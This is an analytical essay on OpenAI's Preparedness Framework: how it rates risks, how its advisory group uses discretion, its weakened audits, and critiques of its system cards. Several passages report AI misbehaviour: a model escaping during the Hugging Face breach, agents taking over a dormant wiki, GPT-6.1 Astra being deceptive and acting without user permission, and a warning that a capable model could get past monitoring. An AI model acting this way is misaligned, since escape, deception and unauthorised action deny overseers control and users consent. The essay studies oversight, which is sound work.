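Version 2 has no matching rule for scores that cross the threshold. On a strict reading, the group can find a model below High only if its scores stayed low, so if a score is high, the group must either accept that the model is High or ask for more evidence. But OpenAI introduces the group's options with "These can include", which suggests that the list is incomplete. On this looser reading, the group could find a model below High despite its scores, using the "holistic judgment" that version 2 allows.

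OpenAI's later wording favours the looser reading. In version 2, the sentence about holistic judgment concerns a finding that a model has reached a threshold. In its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, OpenAI applies the same judgment to whether a threshold "has or has not been reached". It adds that some tests can help rule out a dangerous capability but that passing them doesn't establish that a model has it, which fits the inability argument.

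Version 2 also doesn't specify how many tests have to cross their thresholds. Suppose three independent tests each flag 80% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones. If one flag is enough, OpenAI would catch about 99% of the dangerous models but also flag 27% of the harmless ones. If all three tests must flag a model, OpenAI would flag almost no harmless models but catch only 51% of the dangerous ones.

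For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI required a model to pass all three of its cybersecurity tests before it would consider a High rating. This is sensible if each test reliably detects the skill it measures and a severe attack requires all three skills. If the tests sometimes miss a skill, requiring all three makes OpenAI more likely to rate a model below High by mistake.

OpenAI also doesn't specify what deep-dive result would settle the question, or state outright that a release must wait for that result. The wording implies a wait, since the Safety Advisory Group asks for a deep dive when it can't yet make a recommendation, but leadership can act without a recommendation.

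To check a verdict, a reader would need to know the indicative thresholds, when OpenAI set them and which ones the model crossed. If the group cleared a model that had crossed one, the reader would also need to see the evidence that outweighed the score. It would also help to know whether any member disagreed and whether leadership followed the recommendation. OpenAI promises to keep an internal record of the group's decisions and reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive material.

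### Expert discretion, for and against

Under a fixed rule, ratings would sometimes be based on numbers that everyone involved knew to be wrong. Deep research found solutions to hacking challenges online, and an automated grader passed some of GPT-4o's failed attempts at replication. These cases show why OpenAI lists the "methodological robustness" of results among the things the group should consider. Tests also go out of date. GPT-4o already beat the human average in virology, so a rule based on that average would have rated it High when almost nobody thought it was.

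Discretion can also make a rating stricter. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High although it did no better than o3 on written tests when compared with human scores. In the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI cites such past decisions as an example of a safety margin, but it does not commit to doing the same whenever it can't rule out a capability.

The case against discretion is strongest when the group uses it to clear a model. Suppose 300 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and a fairly good test flags 240 of the dangerous ones and 35 of the harmless ones. Suppose the group then reviews the flagged models skillfully, clearing 80% of the harmless ones and only 10% of the dangerous ones. It would clear 28 harmless models and 24 dangerous ones, so almost half of the models it cleared would be dangerous.

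The same reviewers do much better with a test that raises many false alarms. If the test flags all 300 dangerous models and 420 of the 700 harmless ones, the reviewers clear 336 harmless models and 30 dangerous ones, so about 8% of the cleared models are dangerous. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that reviewers should need much stronger evidence to overrule a good test than a poor one. OpenAI publishes no such requirement.

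Commercial pressure is likely to push errors towards ratings that are too low. A High rating can delay a launch and add costs, while the people harmed by a wrong below-High rating are outside the company. The group that assessed GPT-4o had little time to analyse the results before the launch date OpenAI had already set. Under these conditions, even honest experts could give a borderline model the benefit of the doubt.

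The sensible compromise is to let the Safety Advisory Group raise a rating on judgment alone, but to require written reasons and some outside evidence before it clears a model whose scores crossed the threshold. This would keep most of the benefits of expertise, because if a test is bad, the group can usually document its flaws easily.

### Who appoints the group and who can overrule it

The Safety Advisory Group is a panel of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The company's leadership appoints the group's members for renewable one-year terms and chooses the chair, who makes the group's final decisions when needed. Leadership can also decide without the group, which OpenAI says has no power to "filibuster". One person can therefore choose the advisers and then reject their advice or never ask for it.

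OpenAI can defend this arrangement because it makes one person clearly responsible and lets the company act quickly when a danger appears. A group with a veto could block an urgent precaution as easily as a release. But under this arrangement the group only advises the chief executive, and the board is the only body that can check the chief executive's decisions.

Version 1 gave the board more information by default.

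| Matter | Version 1 (2023) | Version 2 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Appointing the group | Leadership, in consultation with the board | Leadership |
| Informing the board | Monthly reports, and documents on decisions without the board having to ask | The board's committee has "visibility into processes" and can require reports |
| Informing employees | Reports and decisions visible inside the company, with redactions | A summary on request, with limits |
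| Checking test results | Independent third parties audit them | Third parties test some models, under conditions |
| Emergency drills | At least once a year, as a recommendation | No longer a priority |

The change in reporting matters because a board can't reverse a decision it doesn't know about. Under version 2, the committee might still receive everything it needs, but it may have to know what to ask for.

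Even a well-informed board may find it hard to overrule a chief executive. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, who returned within a week. The next month, Mowshowitz wrote in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* that recent events at OpenAI had shown how important it is to put decisions in the right hands.

The group's wide remit is another weakness. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) said the group evaluates risk levels, thresholds and mitigation strategies. It approves the threat models, which describe how a capability could lead to severe harm, and later judges whether an AI model fits them. If the group overlooks a route to harm at the start, it will probably overlook the same route when it reads the Capabilities Report. This would be one of the best reasons to ask independent experts for an opinion, which the group can do but doesn't have to.

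### From audits to optional outside tests

In version 1, OpenAI promised that "qualified, independent third-parties" would audit its scorecard evaluations by reproducing the results or reviewing the methods. It gave no timetable, but the Safety Advisory Group would decide how often to hold audits, and leadership or the board could request one. In its example scenarios, OpenAI assumed it could find suitable auditors.

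Unlike an audit of this kind, most outside work on OpenAI's models can't show whether OpenAI's own scores are right. METR and Apollo Research, for example, ran their own tests on GPT-4o and o1, and such tests can reveal abilities that OpenAI missed. An auditor who tried to reproduce o3's 43% on the laboratory-protocol test in April 2025 might have found the contamination that OpenAI corrected in July.

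Version 2 drops the promise to audit capability results. If OpenAI decides that a release "warrants deeper testing", it will work with third parties to evaluate the model "when available and feasible". It may also ask outsiders to attack the safeguards, particularly for models above High. Regular third-party audits remain only for the security controls that protect High models against theft.

Under these conditions, outsiders are least likely to check a model with low risk scores, even though errors that understate risk do the most damage.

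OpenAI has often done more than version 2 requires. METR and Irregular tested o3, which OpenAI rated below High. Help Net Security reported that OpenAI would ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to evaluate Astra's hacking abilities before release. These checks are valuable, but OpenAI chooses when to seek them. In the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI says only that it "may" seek input from external experts.

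OpenAI now supports outside assessment as public policy. In September 2026, it backed four California bills, including one on infrastructure for independent safety assessments and one on standards for AI auditors. Mowshowitz reported in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also planned to form a safety standards body by early 2027. Neither step restores the audits to the Preparedness Framework, though common standards would weaken the excuse that no qualified auditor exists.

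### New legal duties in May 2026

When OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, it said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The new document refers readers to version 2 of the Preparedness Framework for how OpenAI makes deployment decisions, so the Safety Advisory Group kept its role.

It does require OpenAI to document why the company considers a model's risks acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which that justification might stop holding. This comes closer to a written argument for a below-High verdict than anything version 2 requires in a Capabilities Report. The risks it covers start at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, far below version 2's definition of severe harm.

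At least every six months, OpenAI will consider whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It can skip an update if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed or if OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. The second exception could apply often at a company that releases models quickly.

Responsibility is also spread more widely. The board of OpenAI Ireland Limited oversees these risks for the European Union, and OpenAI's lawyers manage changes to the document. OpenAI must publish material changes and its reasons for them within 30 days, whereas Version 2 sets no such deadline.

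### The dispute over the Preparedness team

OpenAI reorganised its safety work in the summer of 2026. Heidecke, its head of safety systems, left, and Saachi Jain became interim head. According to the Turkish newspaper report *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı*, the safety department now answers to Mia Glaese, vice-president of research and safety. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, argued that joining research and safety would give safety engineers a say much earlier in decisions about models and launches. This is an advantage, since problems are easier to fix during training than in launch week. But the arrangement also makes one executive responsible for both research and checking that research.

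On 17 August, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. Senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with separate people responsible for biology and cybersecurity. No one appeared to have lost their job.

OpenAI denied the report the next day. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said, adding that the research leaders for all three tracked categories reported to Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story. In both accounts, different people lead the work in different areas, so the dispute is mostly about whether this arrangement still counts as a team.

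Version 1 gave the Preparedness team the job of running the tests, maintaining the scorecard and writing the monthly report, so the answer would have mattered under that version. Version 2's decision rules don't mention such a team, so OpenAI could reorganise the team without breaking them.

Constantin argued that no single team now had a full view of the risks, which could matter because dangerous abilities interact. OpenAI warns in version 2 that a model skilled at both hacking and long independent work could get past the monitoring OpenAI relies on to track every other risk. The Safety Advisory Group still reviews all the categories together, and Jain oversees all three research leaders. But the group depends on the reports it receives, and specialists who each report on their own area may miss a danger that arises from a combination of areas.

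### The rewrite and the move towards safety cases

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) linked the decision to Astra's possible Critical capabilities and to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

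This is the basic danger of making safeguards depend on an estimate of capability. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and aims to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying activity. The rule still depends on how capable a model is, but OpenAI doesn't have to show first that the model has a particular dangerous ability.

OpenAI also changed what it would disclose about AI misbehaviour. The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* (2026) described a new framework for reporting cases of misalignment, which OpenAI published in September with six reports. Two weeks earlier, Reuters had reported that OpenAI officials knew the company's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki but chose not to disclose this. OpenAI replied that the episode was not a security incident and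 resembled behaviour it had already reported.

On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally, these documents would become full safety cases, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". OpenAI said it was working on a framework to codify the practice.

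A proper safety case would correct the imbalance between the Capabilities Report and the Safeguards Report, because OpenAI would have to argue for safety even when it thought a model was weak. The proposal would also move the decision earlier, from release to training. Mowshowitz wasn't sure this would be enough, but thought that if OpenAI fully implemented it, it would be "miles ahead of where we are today".

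OpenAI also withheld GPT-6.1 Astra that month, for reasons outside the capability thresholds. According to Jain, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and carried out tasks without asking users for permission. The decision is evidence that concerns raised in internal testing can stop a launch. But OpenAI was already selling GPT-6 Astra, so it is less clear how the company would act if a withheld model were far ahead of its rivals.

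OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use by employees, and another before external release. Each review covers the model and its safeguards together, so OpenAI can accept less certainty about a model's behaviour during research if the model is well isolated. Reviewing a model before employees use it helps with the risks of internal use, which a test just before public release would catch too late.

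According to the post, OpenAI's determinations at each stage "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board's committee. This is looser than version 2, under which the group reviews every deployment the framework covers. The phrase may apply only to the stages before public release, where version 2 often gave the group no role, and in that case the group's influence has grown. If it also applies to public releases, the group has lost a guaranteed review.

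The new version of the framework should settle this, but OpenAI had apparently not published it three months after announcing it, so Version 2 still applied.

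## What the published ratings leave out

The public verdict in each category is only a few words long, whatever the Safety Advisory Group discusses. The table lists the 21 verdicts on the six systems, counting o3 and o4-mini as one. OpenAI rarely states the premise that a verdict depends on most, so the premises in the last column are reconstructions.

| System | Category | Wording | Premise that bore most weight |
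|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Cybersecurity | Low | A model that greatly speeds up skilled attackers would solve more challenges alone |
| | Biological threats | Low | Better written answers are not meaningful help with a weapon |
| | Persuasion | "Borderline medium"; Medium on the scorecard | Beating human writers in 3 of 12 cases is just enough for Medium |
| | Model autonomy | Low | Occasional success at coding does not count |
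| o1 | Cybersecurity | Low | As for GPT-4o |
| | CBRN | Medium | The model cannot replace hands-on laboratory skill |
| | Persuasion | Medium | A High model would out-argue nearly everyone on a forum |
| | Model autonomy | Low | Failure to acquire resources outweighs success at coding |
| Deep research | Cybersecurity | Medium | Hacking challenges are much easier than real operations |
| | CBRN | Medium, with an "on the cusp" warning | A useful coach would match experts at troubleshooting |
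| | Persuasion | Medium | The product is too slow and costly for mass campaigns |
| | Model autonomy | Medium | Reproducing specified code changes is not open-ended research |
| o3 and o4-mini | Biology and chemistry | Does not reach High | A useful coach would match a consensus of experts |
| | Cybersecurity | Does not reach High | A High model could break into a simple network |
| | AI self-improvement | Does not reach High | Work done alone shows how much a model helps researchers |
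| ChatGPT agent | Biology and chemistry | Treated as High | Several small gains may have crossed the threshold |
| | Cybersecurity | Below High | As for o3 |
| | AI self-improvement | Below High | As for o3 |
| GPT-5 | Biology and chemistry | Treated as High | As for ChatGPT agent |
| | Cybersecurity | Below High | Better tools or more time would not have changed the failures |
| | AI self-improvement | Below High | As for o3 |

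### Different models with the same rating

Nineteen of the 21 verdicts are below High, a rating that covers a wide range of capability. OpenAI rated both GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below High in cybersecurity, although GPT-5 failed on all four simulated networks for which OpenAI published results and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max got through all four. Medium was a narrower level, but in biology it still covered both o1 and deep research.

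Under version 1, OpenAI also gave each model an overall level equal to its highest category rating. GPT-4o, o1 and deep research were therefore all Medium overall, though GPT-4o was Medium in one category, o1 in two and deep research in all four. If every category is rated either Low or Medium, 15 of the 16 possible combinations give an overall Medium.

Version 1 set a model's overall risk level to its highest category rating. This makes sense for deciding on a release, but it summarizes the model poorly and ignores how risks can combine. OpenAI wrote in that version that its categories were "likely to interact with each other". For example, a model rated Medium in both persuasion and cybersecurity might help an attacker write a deceptive email and then exploit the resulting access. Version 2 has no overall level, so OpenAI no longer has this problem.

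### Confidence, disagreement and contrary evidence

OpenAI does not give the probability that any of these verdicts is wrong or say how far the model was from the next level. As in the earlier invented example, good and poor tests can produce the same verdict but leave very different chances that the model is dangerous.

OpenAI also doesn't say whether the Safety Advisory Group's members agreed. The wording sometimes reveals doubt, as with GPT-4o's "borderline medium", but a reader can't tell whether everyone was unsure or members were confident but disagreed.

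System cards often include evidence against a rating without labelling it as such. In April 2025, OpenAI reported that one version of o3 reached the level of the median scientist on a laboratory-protocol test. It didn't identify this result as the main evidence against its rating or explain why other evidence outweighed it. Version 1 of the framework set a better standard for changes to the framework itself, since anyone proposing a change had to summarise the evidence for it "and evidence against".

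Outside tests also have gaps. *Audit Cards* (2025) examined existing evaluation reports and found that most omitted the evaluators' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and access to the model. OpenAI's system cards give some of this information but can leave out an outside tester's findings altogether, as the o3 card did.

### The sample scorecard and the published one

OpenAI had designed a fuller format for its ratings. The sample scorecard in version 1 has columns for risk before and after mitigations, and rows for the four categories and "Unknown Unknowns". After the table, OpenAI gives a short justification for each category's level, followed by the test results that support it.

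In Version 1, OpenAI did not promise to publish the full scorecard. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on that version, criticized OpenAI for not yet launching the scorecard and for providing only "illustrative" tests.

OpenAI's published scorecard for GPT-4o gives one risk level for each of four categories. The release rule printed beside it applies to risk after mitigations, but the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation was about GPT-4o before mitigations. This doesn't affect the release decision, because a model that is Medium without mitigations should be no riskier with them. But readers can't tell whether the mitigations made any difference.

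The missing row for unknown risks is a smaller loss. In the sample, OpenAI rated these risks Low before and after mitigations, but without the justification and list of tests it gave for the other four rows. It is hard to see what could support a Low rating for risks nobody has identified. A short account of where OpenAI had looked for new dangers and what it had found would have been more useful than a rating.

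The most serious omission is the justification for the ratings. To support a Low rating in cybersecurity, the sample compares the model with people on conceptual questions and with commercial software on unscrambling code, and measures how much the model helps professionals find bugs. Each result includes a comparison that shows why it points to Low. In the published cards, OpenAI usually gives the model's score and sometimes a human score, but leaves the reader to work out why the result supports the rating.

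Under version 2, the scorecard became an internal document. When it announced that version, OpenAI described the Capabilities Report as the renamed scorecard. OpenAI still publishes its findings with each frontier model, but the report itself goes to the Safety Advisory Group.

### Why testing the protected model again can mislead

Version 1 of the framework required the same tests before and after mitigations. In the sample scorecard, a model can buy server space before mitigations but fails to do so afterwards, and its autonomy rating drops from Medium to Low. However, the model may still be able to buy server space and have only learned to refuse.

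Suppose a model can answer 60% of a set of dangerous questions correctly, but its safeguards make it refuse 95% of them. It will score about 3%. If an attacker can defeat half of those refusals, the score rises to about 32%. The 3% correctly measures what the model does when someone asks directly, but treating it as a measure of what the model can do would be a serious mistake.

This is the main reason to call the approach "flawed", a word OpenAI uses in version 2. The tests can also miss a safeguard that works. Version 1 suggested restricting a dangerous model to trusted users, which might greatly reduce the risk without changing the model's test scores.

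Repeating the tests is more useful when a safeguard is supposed to remove knowledge. If OpenAI filters dangerous material out of the training data, a lower score is some evidence that the filtering worked, provided the model isn't just refusing. OpenAI had also intended to test the protected model under the "worst known case", which could have included attempts to defeat its refusals. The planned method was therefore better than simply rerunning the tests, but it still meant expressing the quality of every safeguard as a capability level.

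Version 2 separates the two questions, but OpenAI promises to publish information about safeguards only for models above the High threshold. The second column may therefore have no replacement for models below it, though OpenAI did describe o3's biology safeguards.

### Stein-Perlman's review of three companies

Stein-Perlman's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* compares reports by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. For each company, he asks whether it explains why its results mean that a model is safe, and what results would change that conclusion. He found all three weak on both points. DeepMind published six multiple-choice biology results for Gemini 2.5 Pro without human scores. Anthropic mentioned "thresholds" for many of its tests but mostly didn't explain what they meant or which ones its conclusion depended on.

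Two of his criticisms of OpenAI are too strong. He writes that deep research solved 70% of the professional hacking challenges without the internet, but it solved 70% with browsing and 47% without. He also writes that o3 matched or beat the expert baseline on three of its four biology tests, but most versions of o3 scored below the median scientist on one of them.

His main criticism still holds after both corrections, because OpenAI doesn't say what score would have indicated danger in either case. Without that score, readers can't tell whether the difference between 47% and 70% matters.

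Stein-Perlman also shows how much the number of attempts allowed can change a score. DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research, based on single attempts. When it recalculated the score to allow several attempts, it got about 0.72. OpenAI allowed only one attempt on tests of this kind, which he thought understated a model's usefulness because people can often try several times and keep the best answer. He admits that he cherry-picked his examples of weak testing, so they show possible problems but can't be used to estimate how common those problems are.

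### The STREAM standard

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) turned complaints of this kind into a checklist of 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological tests. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies. A report gets full, partial or no credit for each criterion. The criteria cover how the developer built and graded a test, which model was tested, how people performed, and how the developer interpreted the result.

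One criterion covers what score would rule a dangerous capability in or out, and whether the developer chose that score before running the test. In the paper's example, a score below 60%, the level of a human novice, is strong evidence against the capability. A higher score is only "minor evidence" for it and leads to more tests. An inability argument should treat scores this way. Other criteria cover how long the developer had to interpret the results before release and whether there were notable disagreements about them.

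In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the checklist to the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of the researchers graded the report independently, and all three then settled any disagreements. They also invited the companies to object. All three companies published their reports before the standard existed, so the grades measure how useful the reports were to readers, not whether the companies broke a rule.

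| Report | Best-documented test | Criteria met fully or partly |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 11 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4 | A set of laboratory-biology questions | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Virology or weapons-knowledge questions | 5 of 19 |

OpenAI scored highest on this measure, but it met only 8 of 22 criteria for its long written questions on making a weapon. None of the three companies stated concrete conditions under which it would abandon its conclusion, fully described how it had drawn out the model's abilities, or published an example question.

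The virology scores in OpenAI's card could mislead readers because they showed no progress from o1 to o3 when there had been some. OpenAI used a version of the test in which the model picks one correct answer, and both models scored 59%. On a harder version, in which the model must pick every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI disclosed which format it used, and SecureBio, which created the test, didn't recommend the harder version until later. But OpenAI could have warned that the easier version might no longer distinguish between strong models.

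A developer could meet every STREAM criterion and still run bad tests or release a dangerous model, because the standard covers only reporting. The standard's first version leaves out expert red-teaming and experiments with human participants, which provided some of OpenAI's best evidence for o1 and ChatGPT agent.

### Whether a rating guarantees any action

Even a clear rating would not settle what OpenAI has to do about it. In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) examined version 2 using affordance theory, which studies what an object makes possible, for whom and under what conditions. They classified each of the framework's rules for OpenAI's leadership, the Safety Advisory Group and the board's safety committee by whether it demands, requests, encourages, allows, discourages or refuses an action. They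 also compared the framework's coverage with a list of 24 AI risk categories compiled at MIT.

One paper concludes that the framework requests evaluation in three of the 24 categories and demands it in none. It also argues that by dropping the Low and Medium levels, OpenAI encourages the release of systems with "Medium" capabilities for severe harm.

The first conclusion follows largely from the method. In this theory, a demand is something nobody can work around, and Coggins and colleagues stress that the framework is only a PDF file. Any voluntary company policy would fail that test, so failing it is little evidence of whether OpenAI's policy is better or worse than another company's. The conclusion is still a fair warning to anyone who treats a rating as a guarantee.

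The argument about Medium is weaker. Version 1 also allowed the release of Medium models, and the phrase "Medium capabilities for severe harm" makes them sound closer to mass casualties than that version's definitions do.

### The case for brief ratings

OpenAI has good reasons not to publish everything. A detailed biology question might help someone build a weapon, and any published question may end up in later models' training data, which would spoil the test. Version 2 therefore lets OpenAI redact or summarise its results to protect safety or intellectual property.

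These reasons apply much more to test questions than to the missing parts of the argument. An attacker would learn very little from a pass mark, the number of participants in a study or an estimate of the chance of error. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer show any hazardous details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from that body in the report. OpenAI already works with two such institutes. A developer can also redact the dangerous parts of an example question, as OpenAI did in 2024.

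OpenAI could add a page of reasoning between the short verdict and the many pages of tests it already publishes, without making the verdict any longer. The short verdict is useful because most people will never read a long system card. A single level per category is easy to remember and compare, and a list of qualifications might confuse more readers than it helped.

OpenAI has disclosed more than its critics sometimes suggest. It has reported failed tests, leaked answers and mistakes by its automated graders, and has warned that its scores may be too low. Reed and colleagues praised its clear explanation of how it changed ProtocolQA from multiple choice to written answers. Much of the criticism of its ratings is possible only because it published these details.

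### Cards and reports from 2026

OpenAI's reasons for its cybersecurity ratings became clearer in 2026, when it applied the three-test rule to GPT-5.3-Codex. Readers can estimate one of the pass marks. GPT-5.2-Codex failed the consistency test with 87% and GPT-5.3-Codex passed with 90%, so the mark was above 87% and no higher than 90%.

OpenAI gave less detail elsewhere. It carried over the High label in biology from earlier models, and it still published no pass mark for AI self-improvement or for Astra's safeguards.

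OpenAI has therefore explained its ratings best when it found a danger or couldn't rule one out. Its explanations for below-High ratings have improved less, although those are the ratings that can leave a model without safeguards. METR reported uncertainty better for GPT-5.6 Sol by giving three estimates, each tied to a stated assumption.

### One verdict written out in full

A fuller verdict can be short and reveal nothing dangerous. The example below, for o3 in cybersecurity, uses real test results, but the pass marks, confidence figure, disagreement and conditions for review are invented because OpenAI published none of these.

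1. **Verdict:** o3 does not reach High in cybersecurity. OpenAI is about 85% confident of this.
2. **Whole operations:** Before testing, OpenAI decided that a High model would break into the simulated online shop in at least 10% of attempts. Given only the goal, o3 failed all 30 times. A model that succeeded 10% of the time would do this badly about 4% of the time.
3. **Finding and exploiting flaws:** OpenAI also decided that a High model would solve at least half of the outside company Irregular's hardest challenges. o3 solved none of the four. This is weaker evidence, because a model that could solve half would fail all four about 6% of the time, and a dangerous model might not need to solve that many.
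4. **Evidence against the verdict:** o3 solved 59% of the professional hacking challenges. It also usually broke into the shop when it had part of the code, so a skilled attacker who could supply that code might get substantial help.
5. **Possible underestimate:** More working time or better tools might raise the scores. OpenAI has not measured by how much.
6. **Disagreement:** One member of the Safety Advisory Group wanted a longer study of the second route to High before release. The others thought Irregular's results were sufficient.
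7. **Review:** OpenAI will reopen the verdict if o3 breaks into either simulated network without being given code, or if new tools raise its score on the professional challenges by ten points.
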